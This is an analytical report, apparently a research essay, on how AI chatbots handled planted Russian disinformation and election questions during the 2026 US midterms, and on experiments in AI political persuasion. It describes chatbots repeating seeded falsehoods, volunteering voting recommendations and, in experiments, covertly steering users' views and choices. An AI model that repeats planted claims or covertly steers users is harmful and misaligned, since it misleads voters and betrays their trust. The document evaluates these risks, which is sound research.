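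The AI summaries above search results did worse. They debunked the false narratives more often than not, but left them unchallenged more often than the search results underneath did. Google's summaries, called AI Overview, debunked most of the narratives. Microsoft Bing's usually failed to debunk them, but they appeared for fewer than half the questions, so that result is based on at most 14 answers. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's summaries no longer appear for the failed questions that NPR showed Microsoft. This removes the bad answers but doesn't show how Bing would handle new false stories.

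Some of the failures contained useful information. Meta AI attributed to the magazine Le Point a claim that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France. Le Point had never published the claim, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI said it couldn't find any official confirmation. NewsGuard's 2025 rule and NPR's rule would both count this answer as a failure, but a researcher who asked only whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim might not. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat after so many paragraphs of disinformation was not much of a defence.

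Google objected that the questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use. That's probably true, but the objection applies equally to its products' good results. Answers to questions about a bombed monastery don't show how Google's AI Overview handles questions about a state legislative race.

### The video about James Talarico

Three months later, on 20 October, the false video about James Talarico appeared in a real campaign. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, the operation whose claims NewsGuard had tested in 2024. In the previous election campaign, the group spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

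NewsGuard tested the chatbots almost 24 hours after the video appeared. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim when asked whether there were accusations of sexual abuse against Talarico, as Jessica Brandt described for the Council on Foreign Relations. The video did contain an accusation, so a literal "yes" would be accurate but would still leave the voter with a false belief. A good answer would have begun by saying that the accusation came from an anonymous video with no evidence behind it.

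Journalists had written about Talarico for months, and the race could have decided control of the Senate, so this case was not a data void in the usual sense. But the accusation was new, and for a few hours little had been published about it besides the video and the posts about it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), dated 21 October, reported that the man whose name the speaker used had said it wasn't him. The rebuttal therefore appeared within about a day of the video, but possibly after NewsGuard had asked its questions. A day is a long time in an election, and Texans were already voting.

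It is also unclear where the chatbots got their answers. The video was too new to be in any model's training data, so they must have found something on the web or followed the suggestion in the question. The pages that Google's AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation, so checking only those links would have revealed nothing wrong with the sources. AI Overview may have used posts that it didn't list.

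Brandt considered it unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted the chatbots or simply benefited from them. The video got 850,000 views in a day, which was already a success by the older standard of social media reach. The case shows that a planted falsehood can spread from a social network into several major AI products during an American election campaign. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the published account covers one question at one moment, and nobody outside the companies knows how many Texans asked anything similar.

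### Why the percentages differ so much

For comparison, a 2026 Demos study tested chatbots on 50 lurid claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, using prompts in English, French and German. The chatbots rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of their answers, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

The other is *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites. It deliberately tested chatbots only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites had covered and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and each repeated the claim in about 70% of them.

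| Test | Chatbots or models | Questions | What counted as repeating or failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 45 each: a third neutral, a third leading, a third malign | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13, all in a neutral yes-or-no form | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, December 2025 | 10 | 30 about Russian claims | Repeating the claim | 20% |
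| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 5 | 50 claims in three languages | Endorsing the claim or treating it as part of a legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 30: half neutral, half leading | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Data voids only | Repeating the claim, even with a rebuttal | About 70% |

The last two columns have to be read together because GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral. If the test had counted only answers that presented the claim as true, the rates would have been about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

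Citations cause the same difficulty. A chatbot that writes "this story comes from Pravda, a propaganda network" and links to the page has cited Pravda, but a careful journalist would do the same. The study by Alyukov and colleagues could report a headline figure of 8% if such links count, or 1% if they don't.

How often chatbots repeat a false claim probably depends most on the claim's age and fame. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) included questions based on past controversies and disputed claims about American elections, five for each of ten states. All six models refuted the false claims at high rates when the questions were in English. Fact-checkers have written about such claims for years, so training data and the web contain many rebuttals. GDI, by contrast, chose claims that nobody had rebutted, and the Talarico video was less than a day old.

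Most of these tests were in English, so they probably overstate how well chatbots do in other languages. ISD found that accuracy on ordinary questions about voting fell by 16% overall when the researchers asked in Spanish. Sadeghi reported that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish in NewsGuard's January 2025 test of seven languages. NPR also described a study in *Nature* in which models answered more positively about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers linked this to the government's control of the Chinese media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. A state that controls most of the text in a language can influence chatbots without planting claims on obscure websites.

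The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's newest model finished in the bottom third. The models had no access to web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), so the test measured only what they had learned in training. Web search could have made their answers better or worse.

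Claude's advantage is less clear with search on. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it debunked the claim. Decode39 reported that 11 Pravda sites had amplified a false claim that 450 Ukrainians a month died crossing a river to avoid the draft, and that Claude had repeated it. A model can recognise familiar propaganda and still accept a new story that its search returns.

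Results also depend on which version is tested. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a model that had since been retired, and had accessed it through the developer interface instead of ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from a finished product with its own checks. These objections are fair, but companies that build their own chatbots often use models through that kind of interface, without ChatGPT's safeguards.

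Chance also affects the results, and a test that asks each question only once would miss this variation. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. In one answer Mistral found no evidence that it had, in another it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added a warning, and in others it presented the capture as fact.

### One chatbot, two scores

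An invented example shows how much the choice of questions can change the rate at which the same chatbot repeats planted claims. Suppose researchers ask it 400 questions about such claims. Half the claims are famous and half are obscure, and the researchers ask 100 neutral questions and 100 leading ones about each kind.

| Questions | Asked | Answers that repeat the claim | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
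| Famous claim, neutral question | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Famous claim, leading question | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Obscure claim, neutral question | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Obscure claim, leading question | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All questions | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |

On the same day, the same chatbot might give 10 bad answers out of 200 (5%) on famous claims and 60 out of 200 (30%) on obscure ones. A team that reports only one of these results could write either that chatbots resist propaganda or that propaganda has got into them, depending on which it chooses.

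The scoring rules can also change the result. If half of the 60 bad answers about obscure claims include a warning that the story is unconfirmed, the second team can report 30% or 15%, depending on whether it still counts those answers as bad. Either choice is honest if the team explains it, but headlines rarely include the explanation.

To estimate how often users see planted claims, researchers would have to weight each kind of question by how often people ask it. If neutral and leading questions were equally common, and one in 50 questions about planted claims concerned an obscure one, the chatbot would repeat the claim in 5.5% of its answers. If half the questions concerned obscure claims, the rate would be 17.5%. These percentages would apply only to people who ask about a planted claim. AI companies could work out the real proportions from their records. Alyukov and colleagues have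 asked them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

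## How often do chatbots mislead voters when nobody has planted anything?

In tests from 2026, chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to between 0% and 14% of questions about how to vote. Most of the errors that researchers traced had ordinary causes, such as an old web page or a recently changed law. A false answer is therefore not enough to show that planted pages misled voters, because chatbots would have made many mistakes during the campaign even if nobody had tried to influence them.

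Before the 2024 election, officials and researchers met at Columbia University to ask five language models basic questions, such as where to find a polling place. All five failed to varying degrees, according to PBS.

### The States United tests

States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT's free tier and the AI summaries in Google Search. The centre, a nonprofit that works with state officials, judged the answers partly by whether they sent voters to official state websites.

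In September and October 2025, its researchers asked how to register, when the primary was, and when the general election was in six swing states. Verifiable errors appeared in about 23 of ChatGPT's 281 answers (8.2%) and 15 of Google's 216 (6.9%). CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* cites wrong lists of candidates and false directions to polling places as examples of these errors, which is puzzling because none of the three questions was about candidates or polling places.

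The second round, in January and February 2026, added questions about mail ballots, polling places and candidates but covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, three of the first round's six states. The researchers found no factual errors in 402 answers. The "nearly one thousand" responses in press coverage are the total from both rounds.

ChatGPT's improvement is probably real, because the second set of questions was broader. Google's result means less, because around 2 February Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions and instead returned a nine-word line and a list of links. All 79 answers collected through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic sites took this form, as did many of the others. These answers contained no claim about a deadline that the researchers could mark wrong.

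The centre also asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and reported that one of the reasons it gave was to make AI search "more monetizable". This answer is poor evidence of Google's motives, because a chatbot isn't a reliable source on its maker's business decisions.

### The test for Innovating for the Public Good

During the campaign, the firm Dewey Digital ran a much larger test, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the firm had collected 151,872 answers by late October. The questions covered 63 close races and used the exact wording of popular Google autocomplete searches.

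In a sample of chatbot answers from October, 13.9% of those about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

Results varied widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the overall average implies a rate of about 7% for the other four.

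NPR described the test on 2 November and reported the companies' replies. Anthropic said that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit responded that it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because someone using the developer interface wouldn't see the banner in Claude's app that sends people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the text above it, and if results on the web were comparable, the interface would explain little of the error rate. Microsoft doesn't dispute the October figure in its reply, and only repeating the test could show whether Copilot has improved.

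### Four kinds of error

Outdated deadlines are among the easiest errors to explain. In June, ISD asked six models about voting rules in ten states. In Arizona, if officials can't verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Asked about this deadline, every model except Gemini gave the old one, five business days after Election Day. For 2026 the law allowed five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday the 8th, but a voter who trusted the outdated answer might have waited until Tuesday the 10th.

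Other answers got the rules wrong. Several stated that anyone could return another person's ballot, but some states restrict this, and breaking those rules can be a crime. Meta's model also wrongly gave the election date as 4 November in two answers.

The chatbots' main weakness in the States United tests was leaving out candidates. ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate for governor in 88.9% of its answers about who was running. The centre's percentages by product and by state are consistent with 16 answers out of 18, a small enough sample that the exact rate is uncertain. Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and was still accepting filings, accounted for most of the problem. Thania Sanchez, who leads the centre's research, told CyberScoop that a chatbot would name the Republican and the Democrat but not the third-party candidates, so the voter would think only two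 people were running.

Chatbots also list races that don't exist and put candidates in the wrong race. In the Washington Post's test of AI voter guides, Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude presented Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents for a Senate seat in Wyoming, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

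The fourth kind is a recommendation the voter didn't ask for. Suppose a voter asks where two candidates, Alder and Birch, stand on housing, and the chatbot adds that Alder would suit the voter better. Every fact in the answer may be correct. Published examples come mostly from tests that invited a recommendation, but Grok went further in Ekō's Brazilian study when it told a fictional conservative voter that voting for Lula made no sense. The American tests of voting information didn't measure how often chatbots volunteer such advice.

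### Why the rates don't compare

| Test | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | Answers with a factual error | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, early 2026 | Voting, candidates and counting, three states | Answers with a factual error | 0% for both |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | Answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
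| ISD, June 2026 | Voting rules, ten states, in English | Wrong or outdated answers | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting logistics | Wrong or outdated answers | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Voter guides for addresses in every county | Wrong congressional district, where the guide named one | 22% |

Some of this variation comes from how hard the questions were. Every newspaper prints the date of a general election, but few sources explain how to fix a rejected signature. ISD chose states with recent changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so its rate is probably higher than a national average would be.

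Results also depend on how directly researchers ask about a fact. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 4 of 36 did. A study that asked only direct questions would find that chatbots usually mention the check, even though most voters who ask broader questions would not be told about it.

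Scoring rules can change a result even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes research by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The share rose to 90% when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. ISD's figure rises from 12% to 29% when incomplete answers are counted too.

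A chatbot can also lower its error rate by saying less. Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots named no congressional district for 48% of addresses and were wrong in 22% of the guides that did name one, or about 11% of all guides. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but only because they usually left the district out. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish answers about voting were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% in English, so people asking in Spanish were at less risk of getting a false deadline but often got no deadline.

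Comparing products within one test is safer. ChatGPT did much better than Claude in the tests by ISD and Innovating for the Public Good. In ISD's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But ISD used developer interfaces for both products, and Innovating for the Public Good used Claude's developer interface for part of its test, so the two results may share a bias. ISD also asked each question only once.

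The main tests used fresh sessions so that earlier conversations couldn't influence the answers, but real users have chat histories that could. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reported that MIT researchers who study how answers differ between users thought it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or systematic bias.

### Ordinary error or manipulation?

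Suppose chatbots give 10,000 answers about the midterms. At the 5.1% rate that Gardner reported for all questions, 510 contain a clear factual error. If planted pages caused 20 of those, a reporter who finds one false answer has about a 4% chance of having found manipulation. If they caused 100, the chance is about 20%. The 20 and 100 are invented, but a false answer alone is weak evidence of manipulation whenever ordinary errors are much more common than planted ones.

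An error that would keep people from voting can also be accidental. All six models ISD tested said in English, Spanish or both that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A voter who believed this might give up on a valid ballot. The mistake more likely came from text written before a 2025 court ruling changed the rule than from a campaign, though someone who saw six products from rival companies make it might well suspect one.

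A partisan link doesn't prove much either. When Dewey Digital asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, 8.3% of the citations were to partisan outlets. Answers across the whole study averaged about ten citations, so at that rate an answer to such a question would include nearly one partisan link on average.

ISD reported that the models it tested did not tend to cite partisan sources when answering ordinary voting questions, and it saw no evidence in their citations that anyone had successfully manipulated training data. Government sites supplied 60% of the links. These findings are reassuring about web search but not about training. ISD collected the answers in June, four months before VisionHeight published its research on the "stronger choice" sites.

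Ordinary errors could also hide real manipulation. If somebody planted a false registration deadline to keep opponents at home, the chatbot's answer would look like one based on an old PDF. Even tracing the answer to a false page wouldn't prove that the error was deliberate, as Kevin Cronin's honest mistake about Burke County shows.

Ordinary error probably reaches more voters than seeding does, because an outdated voting rule can mislead anyone in the state who asks about it, while a planted page matters only in the races it covers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. So only about one election conversation in 50 included a request for the kind of recommendation that the "stronger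 choice" pages offered. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue, and the pages could have influenced some of those answers too.

These figures describe Claude's users, who may differ from the many people who read Google's summaries. Anthropic also expected the share of election questions to rise before the vote. The comparison covers only false answers, not one-sided ones. Unlike a wrong deadline, which can affect supporters of either party, a planted page pushes voters towards a candidate its author chose.

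## Can this change how people vote?

Pages written for chatbots could probably change a small number of votes, but no published study seems to show that they changed any in 2026. A voter would have to ask a chatbot about the race, get an answer based on one of these pages, believe it and vote differently. Surveys give a fair idea of how many people ask, and experiments show how far a chatbot can move opinions. The evidence is weakest on how often chatbots' answers draw on these pages, and nobody has published a figure for how often they draw on the "stronger choice" sites.

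### How many voters ask?

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

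Pew's figure from mid-October was much lower. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of 5,273 adults were using chatbots for this purpose. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and some of them may have been thinking of the summaries in Google Search. Pew asked whether people were already using chatbots, more than two weeks before the election, when some late deciders presumably hadn't started.

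*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) also reports what people wanted from a chatbot. Of those who used one for the election, 76% asked for candidates' positions on issues, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, 65% asked about candidates' lives and careers, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose. These percentages come from 427 people, so each could be off by almost six points. Checking a claim with a chatbot is sensible if the chatbot has independent sources, but if it finds a seeded page, the voter may mistake repetition of the claim for confirmation.

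Pew's headline describes 8% as few people, while McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, wrote of millions of Americans turning to AI for election information. Both descriptions are accurate, since 8% of roughly 270 million adults is more than 20 million people. The share among voters may be a little lower, because adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older ones to use chatbots for the election (11% against 4%), and younger people vote less, especially in midterms.

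Surveys of chatbot use also miss people who see AI summaries in search results but never open a chatbot. In May the polling firm Change Research found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* predicted that many more would come across AI summaries while searching on Google. This matters less for the "stronger choice" sites if Huo was right that Google's products didn't pick them up. But a network that did get into Google's summaries could reach an audience several times larger than Pew's 8%.

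Many people are also uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, including 63% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's April survey, *Views on AI in elections* (2026). But a voter who would never ask a chatbot whom to vote for may still ask it what two candidates would do about rents.

### What chatbots can do when they argue

In the best-known experiments on chatbots and voting, published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues instructed chatbots to change voters' attitudes to candidates. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other, then measured changes in opinions and voting intentions, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). They ran the experiment with more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118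 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections.

The American conversations lasted about six minutes. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* put this at roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reported, and people whose chatbot agreed with them became more convinced. In Canada and Poland, people whose chatbot backed a candidate they opposed moved about ten points.

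One possible reason for the difference is that almost every American already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump. If so, a chatbot might have an even larger effect on opinions about an unknown candidate for county judge, but the experiments didn't include one. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reported that committed partisans also shifted their opinions, so strong party loyalty didn't fully protect people from the effect.

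A shift of 3.9 points on this scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Someone whose rating of Harris rose from 10 to 14 out of 100 during the conversation would still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle of the scale are likely to change sides, and a presidential race has few of them.

*Science* published a companion study at the same time, with more than 42,000 British participants and 19 language models. The models argued about several hundred political issues and moved opinions by an average of around 10 points out of 100. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, summarised the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Tailoring the argument to the person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Including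 more facts and evidence, which researchers call information density, helped much more. The *Nature* experiments suggested the same.

If information is what persuades people, the "stronger choice" sites were badly written, because they give a chatbot little to repeat except a verdict. The Hanover Institute's long reports and the statistics on the Foundation to Battle Injustice's pages are closer to the material that persuaded people in the experiments. A bare verdict might still influence somebody who knows nothing about either candidate and wants a quick answer, particularly if it seems to come from several newspapers. The researchers tested a different mechanism, however.

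Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. However, a later correction reversed the false belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction might not help as much with a seeded page, because a chatbot that treats the page as reliable would repeat its false claims as accurate information.

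The effect of a persuasive conversation also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with its participants in September, months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A voter who asks a chatbot in June will probably have forgotten most of the answer by November, but the effect has no time to fade if someone asks while filling in a mail ballot.

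### When the chatbot is only quoting a page

In all of these experiments, researchers had told the chatbots which side to argue. A chatbot that finds Peach State Bulletin has no such instruction. It summarises the page, probably alongside others, and doesn't look for the voter's objections or try to overcome them. The shifts of four or ten points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of seeding than to a forecast of it.

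Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- For eight weeks, some people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Others used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
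- The rest used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

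This is the best evidence against the more alarming predictions, but a voter asking about Alder and Birch is in a somewhat different position from both groups that were exposed to persuasion. The people with the covert chatbot were mostly using it for something else, and the subject may not have come up often. The voter has raised the subject deliberately and wants an answer, like somebody in the open conversation. But nobody is arguing a case, and the slant may take up only two sentences. The effect could reasonably lie anywhere between the two results, and I expect it to be nearer the lower one for a well-known candidate.

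Some evidence also suggests that a chatbot can shift opinions without being told to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade but still let it give relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from when the AI was told to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice chatbots, conversations also shifted opinions when the chatbot wasn't explicitly told to persuade. A chatbot that neutrally reports one-sided material could therefore have much the same effect as one that argues. But the conversations in these studies were fairly long. Even when the researchers in *Just the Facts* told the AI to be brief, it wrote an average of 588 words, far more than most answers would take from a seeded page.

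A chatbot's apparent neutrality may partly make up for its lack of effort to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

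People are also poor at noticing when an adviser has a hidden aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people made ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisers were secretly instructed to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight, yet 76% to 87% of people still called them helpful. Choosing between unfamiliar fitness trackers is more like choosing between two unknown judges than choosing a president. The comparison is imperfect because the slant came from the advisers' instructions, not from a web page.

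*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment, by an estimated two points or more on each. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI was known to be persuasive. A similar warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, perhaps because evidence against a conspiracy theory is convincing whoever presents it, whereas the effect of an endorsement depends much more on who gives it.

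### An estimate of the votes

To estimate roughly what these findings could mean for one race, suppose 300,000 people vote, about as many as in a typical U.S. House race, and a network of seeded sites supports Alder.

| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote in the race | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| They use AI to learn about the election | 21%, from AP-NORC | 63,000 |
| They ask a question that the sites target | 10%, a guess | 6,300 |
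| They get an answer based on the sites | 20%, a guess | 1,260 |
| They change their vote because of it | 4 in 100, a guess | About 50 |

The 4 in 100 is a guess about votes. It resembles the 3.9-point shift in the *Nature* experiment, but the experiment measured movement on a scale. If all 50 people switch from Birch to Alder, the gap between the candidates changes by 100 votes, or 0.03% of the votes cast, because Birch loses 50 and Alder gains 50.

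Because the calculation is a series of multiplications, doubling any of the percentages doubles the result. The assumption with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | Votes changed | High value | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to learn about the election | 8% | 19 | 40% | 96 |
| Ask a question that the sites target | 2% | 10 | 40% | 202 |
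| Get an answer based on the sites | 1% | 3 | 50% | 126 |
| Change their vote | 0.4 in 100 | 5 | 10 in 100 | 126 |

Some of these values are based on evidence. The 8% is Pew's October figure, and in June Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information of any kind. The low end of the range for targeted questions comes from Anthropic's count, in which about one in 50 election conversations included a request for voting advice. The high end is the 40% of Pew's election users who wanted suggestions about how to choose. The low value for persuasion is a tenth of the starting value, about the ratio between covert and open persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

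The share of answers based on the sites has the widest range, and it could be zero on some products. NewsGuard's audit, in which about half the answers cited a partisan local site, supports the high value, but its questions made such citations more likely. Saved answers to the questions voters really ask, in the races the sites covered, would narrow the estimate much more than better surveys of voters, which would help little.

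The network changes 0.02 votes, effectively none, if every assumption is set to its low value, and 2,400 if every assumption is set to its high value. The high total is very unlikely because all the high values would have to hold at once, but the assumptions aren't independent. People who ask about an obscure race are more likely both to get an answer based on seeded pages and to have no opinion of their own.

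### The sceptics' case

Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Experimenters pay participants to read and respond, whereas a campaign has to compete with everything else in a voter's day. Simon and Sacha Altay had argued more broadly against alarm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

Political scientists make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) counted both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter cost $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, according to Simon, which is a moderate saving. Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion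 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but campaigns would still have to get voters to listen to the chatbots.

Seeding partly avoids this problem, since the voter comes to the chatbot with a question. But the operator of the sites can't increase the number of people who ask. Sceptics can fairly reply that seeding is still limited, by how few voters ask questions rather than by how few pay attention, and Pew's 8% figure supports them.

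Voters also see each candidate's party on the ballot in most American general elections, and many choose by party even if they know nothing else about Alder or Birch. Some elections for judges and local offices don't show a party, so voters in them have less information and more reason to accept a chatbot's suggestion.

### Close races and missing voters

Fifty votes can decide an election. In 2020 Mariannette Miller-Meeks won a House seat in Iowa by six votes out of almost 400,000. In 2017 two candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates tied at 11,608 votes each, and officials settled the race by drawing a name from a bowl.

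Such results are rare, but a network can cover many races. Suppose it supports candidates in 30 close contests with 300,000 voters each, and that without the network every result from a 15,000-vote defeat to a 15,000-vote win is equally likely. Switching 50 votes in a race changes the margin by 100, which would turn defeat into victory in one race out of 300. Across all 30 races, the chance of changing at least one winner is a little under 10%. The estimate of 50 switched votes may well be too high, but a network could have a real chance of changing a result even when its effect in each race is too small to notice.

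Scarce coverage of very small races makes each answer easier to influence, but there are fewer people to ask the question, so a network would change few votes. With the same percentages, it would change fewer than two in a county judgeship race with 10,000 voters. If half the relevant answers relied on the sites and 10 in 100 readers changed their vote, it would change about ten.

The low cost makes even poor odds attractive. If a network cost $500 and changed 50 votes in a single race, each vote would cost $10, far below the $48 to $75 that Chen and colleagues estimated for persuading a voter with a chatbot. If it changed none, the operator would have lost only $500. So people may keep building these sites even if the sceptics are right about the effect.

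Keeping people from voting doesn't require changing their political opinions. A voter who firmly supports Birch could still miss the election after reading a false deadline. Each such voter changes the gap between the candidates by one vote, whereas a voter who switches from Birch to Alder changes it by two. AP-NORC found that 12% had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, so there is an audience for this information.

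But a false deadline would also mislead Alder's supporters, unless the operator found a subject that mainly one side asks about. Election offices also publish the correct dates, so a seeded page would compete with an authoritative source. The "stronger choice" sites promoted candidates, and their published descriptions don't mention false voting rules.

### After the midterms

Two weeks after the American vote, the economist Karthik Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the results showed no signs of AI persuasion. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

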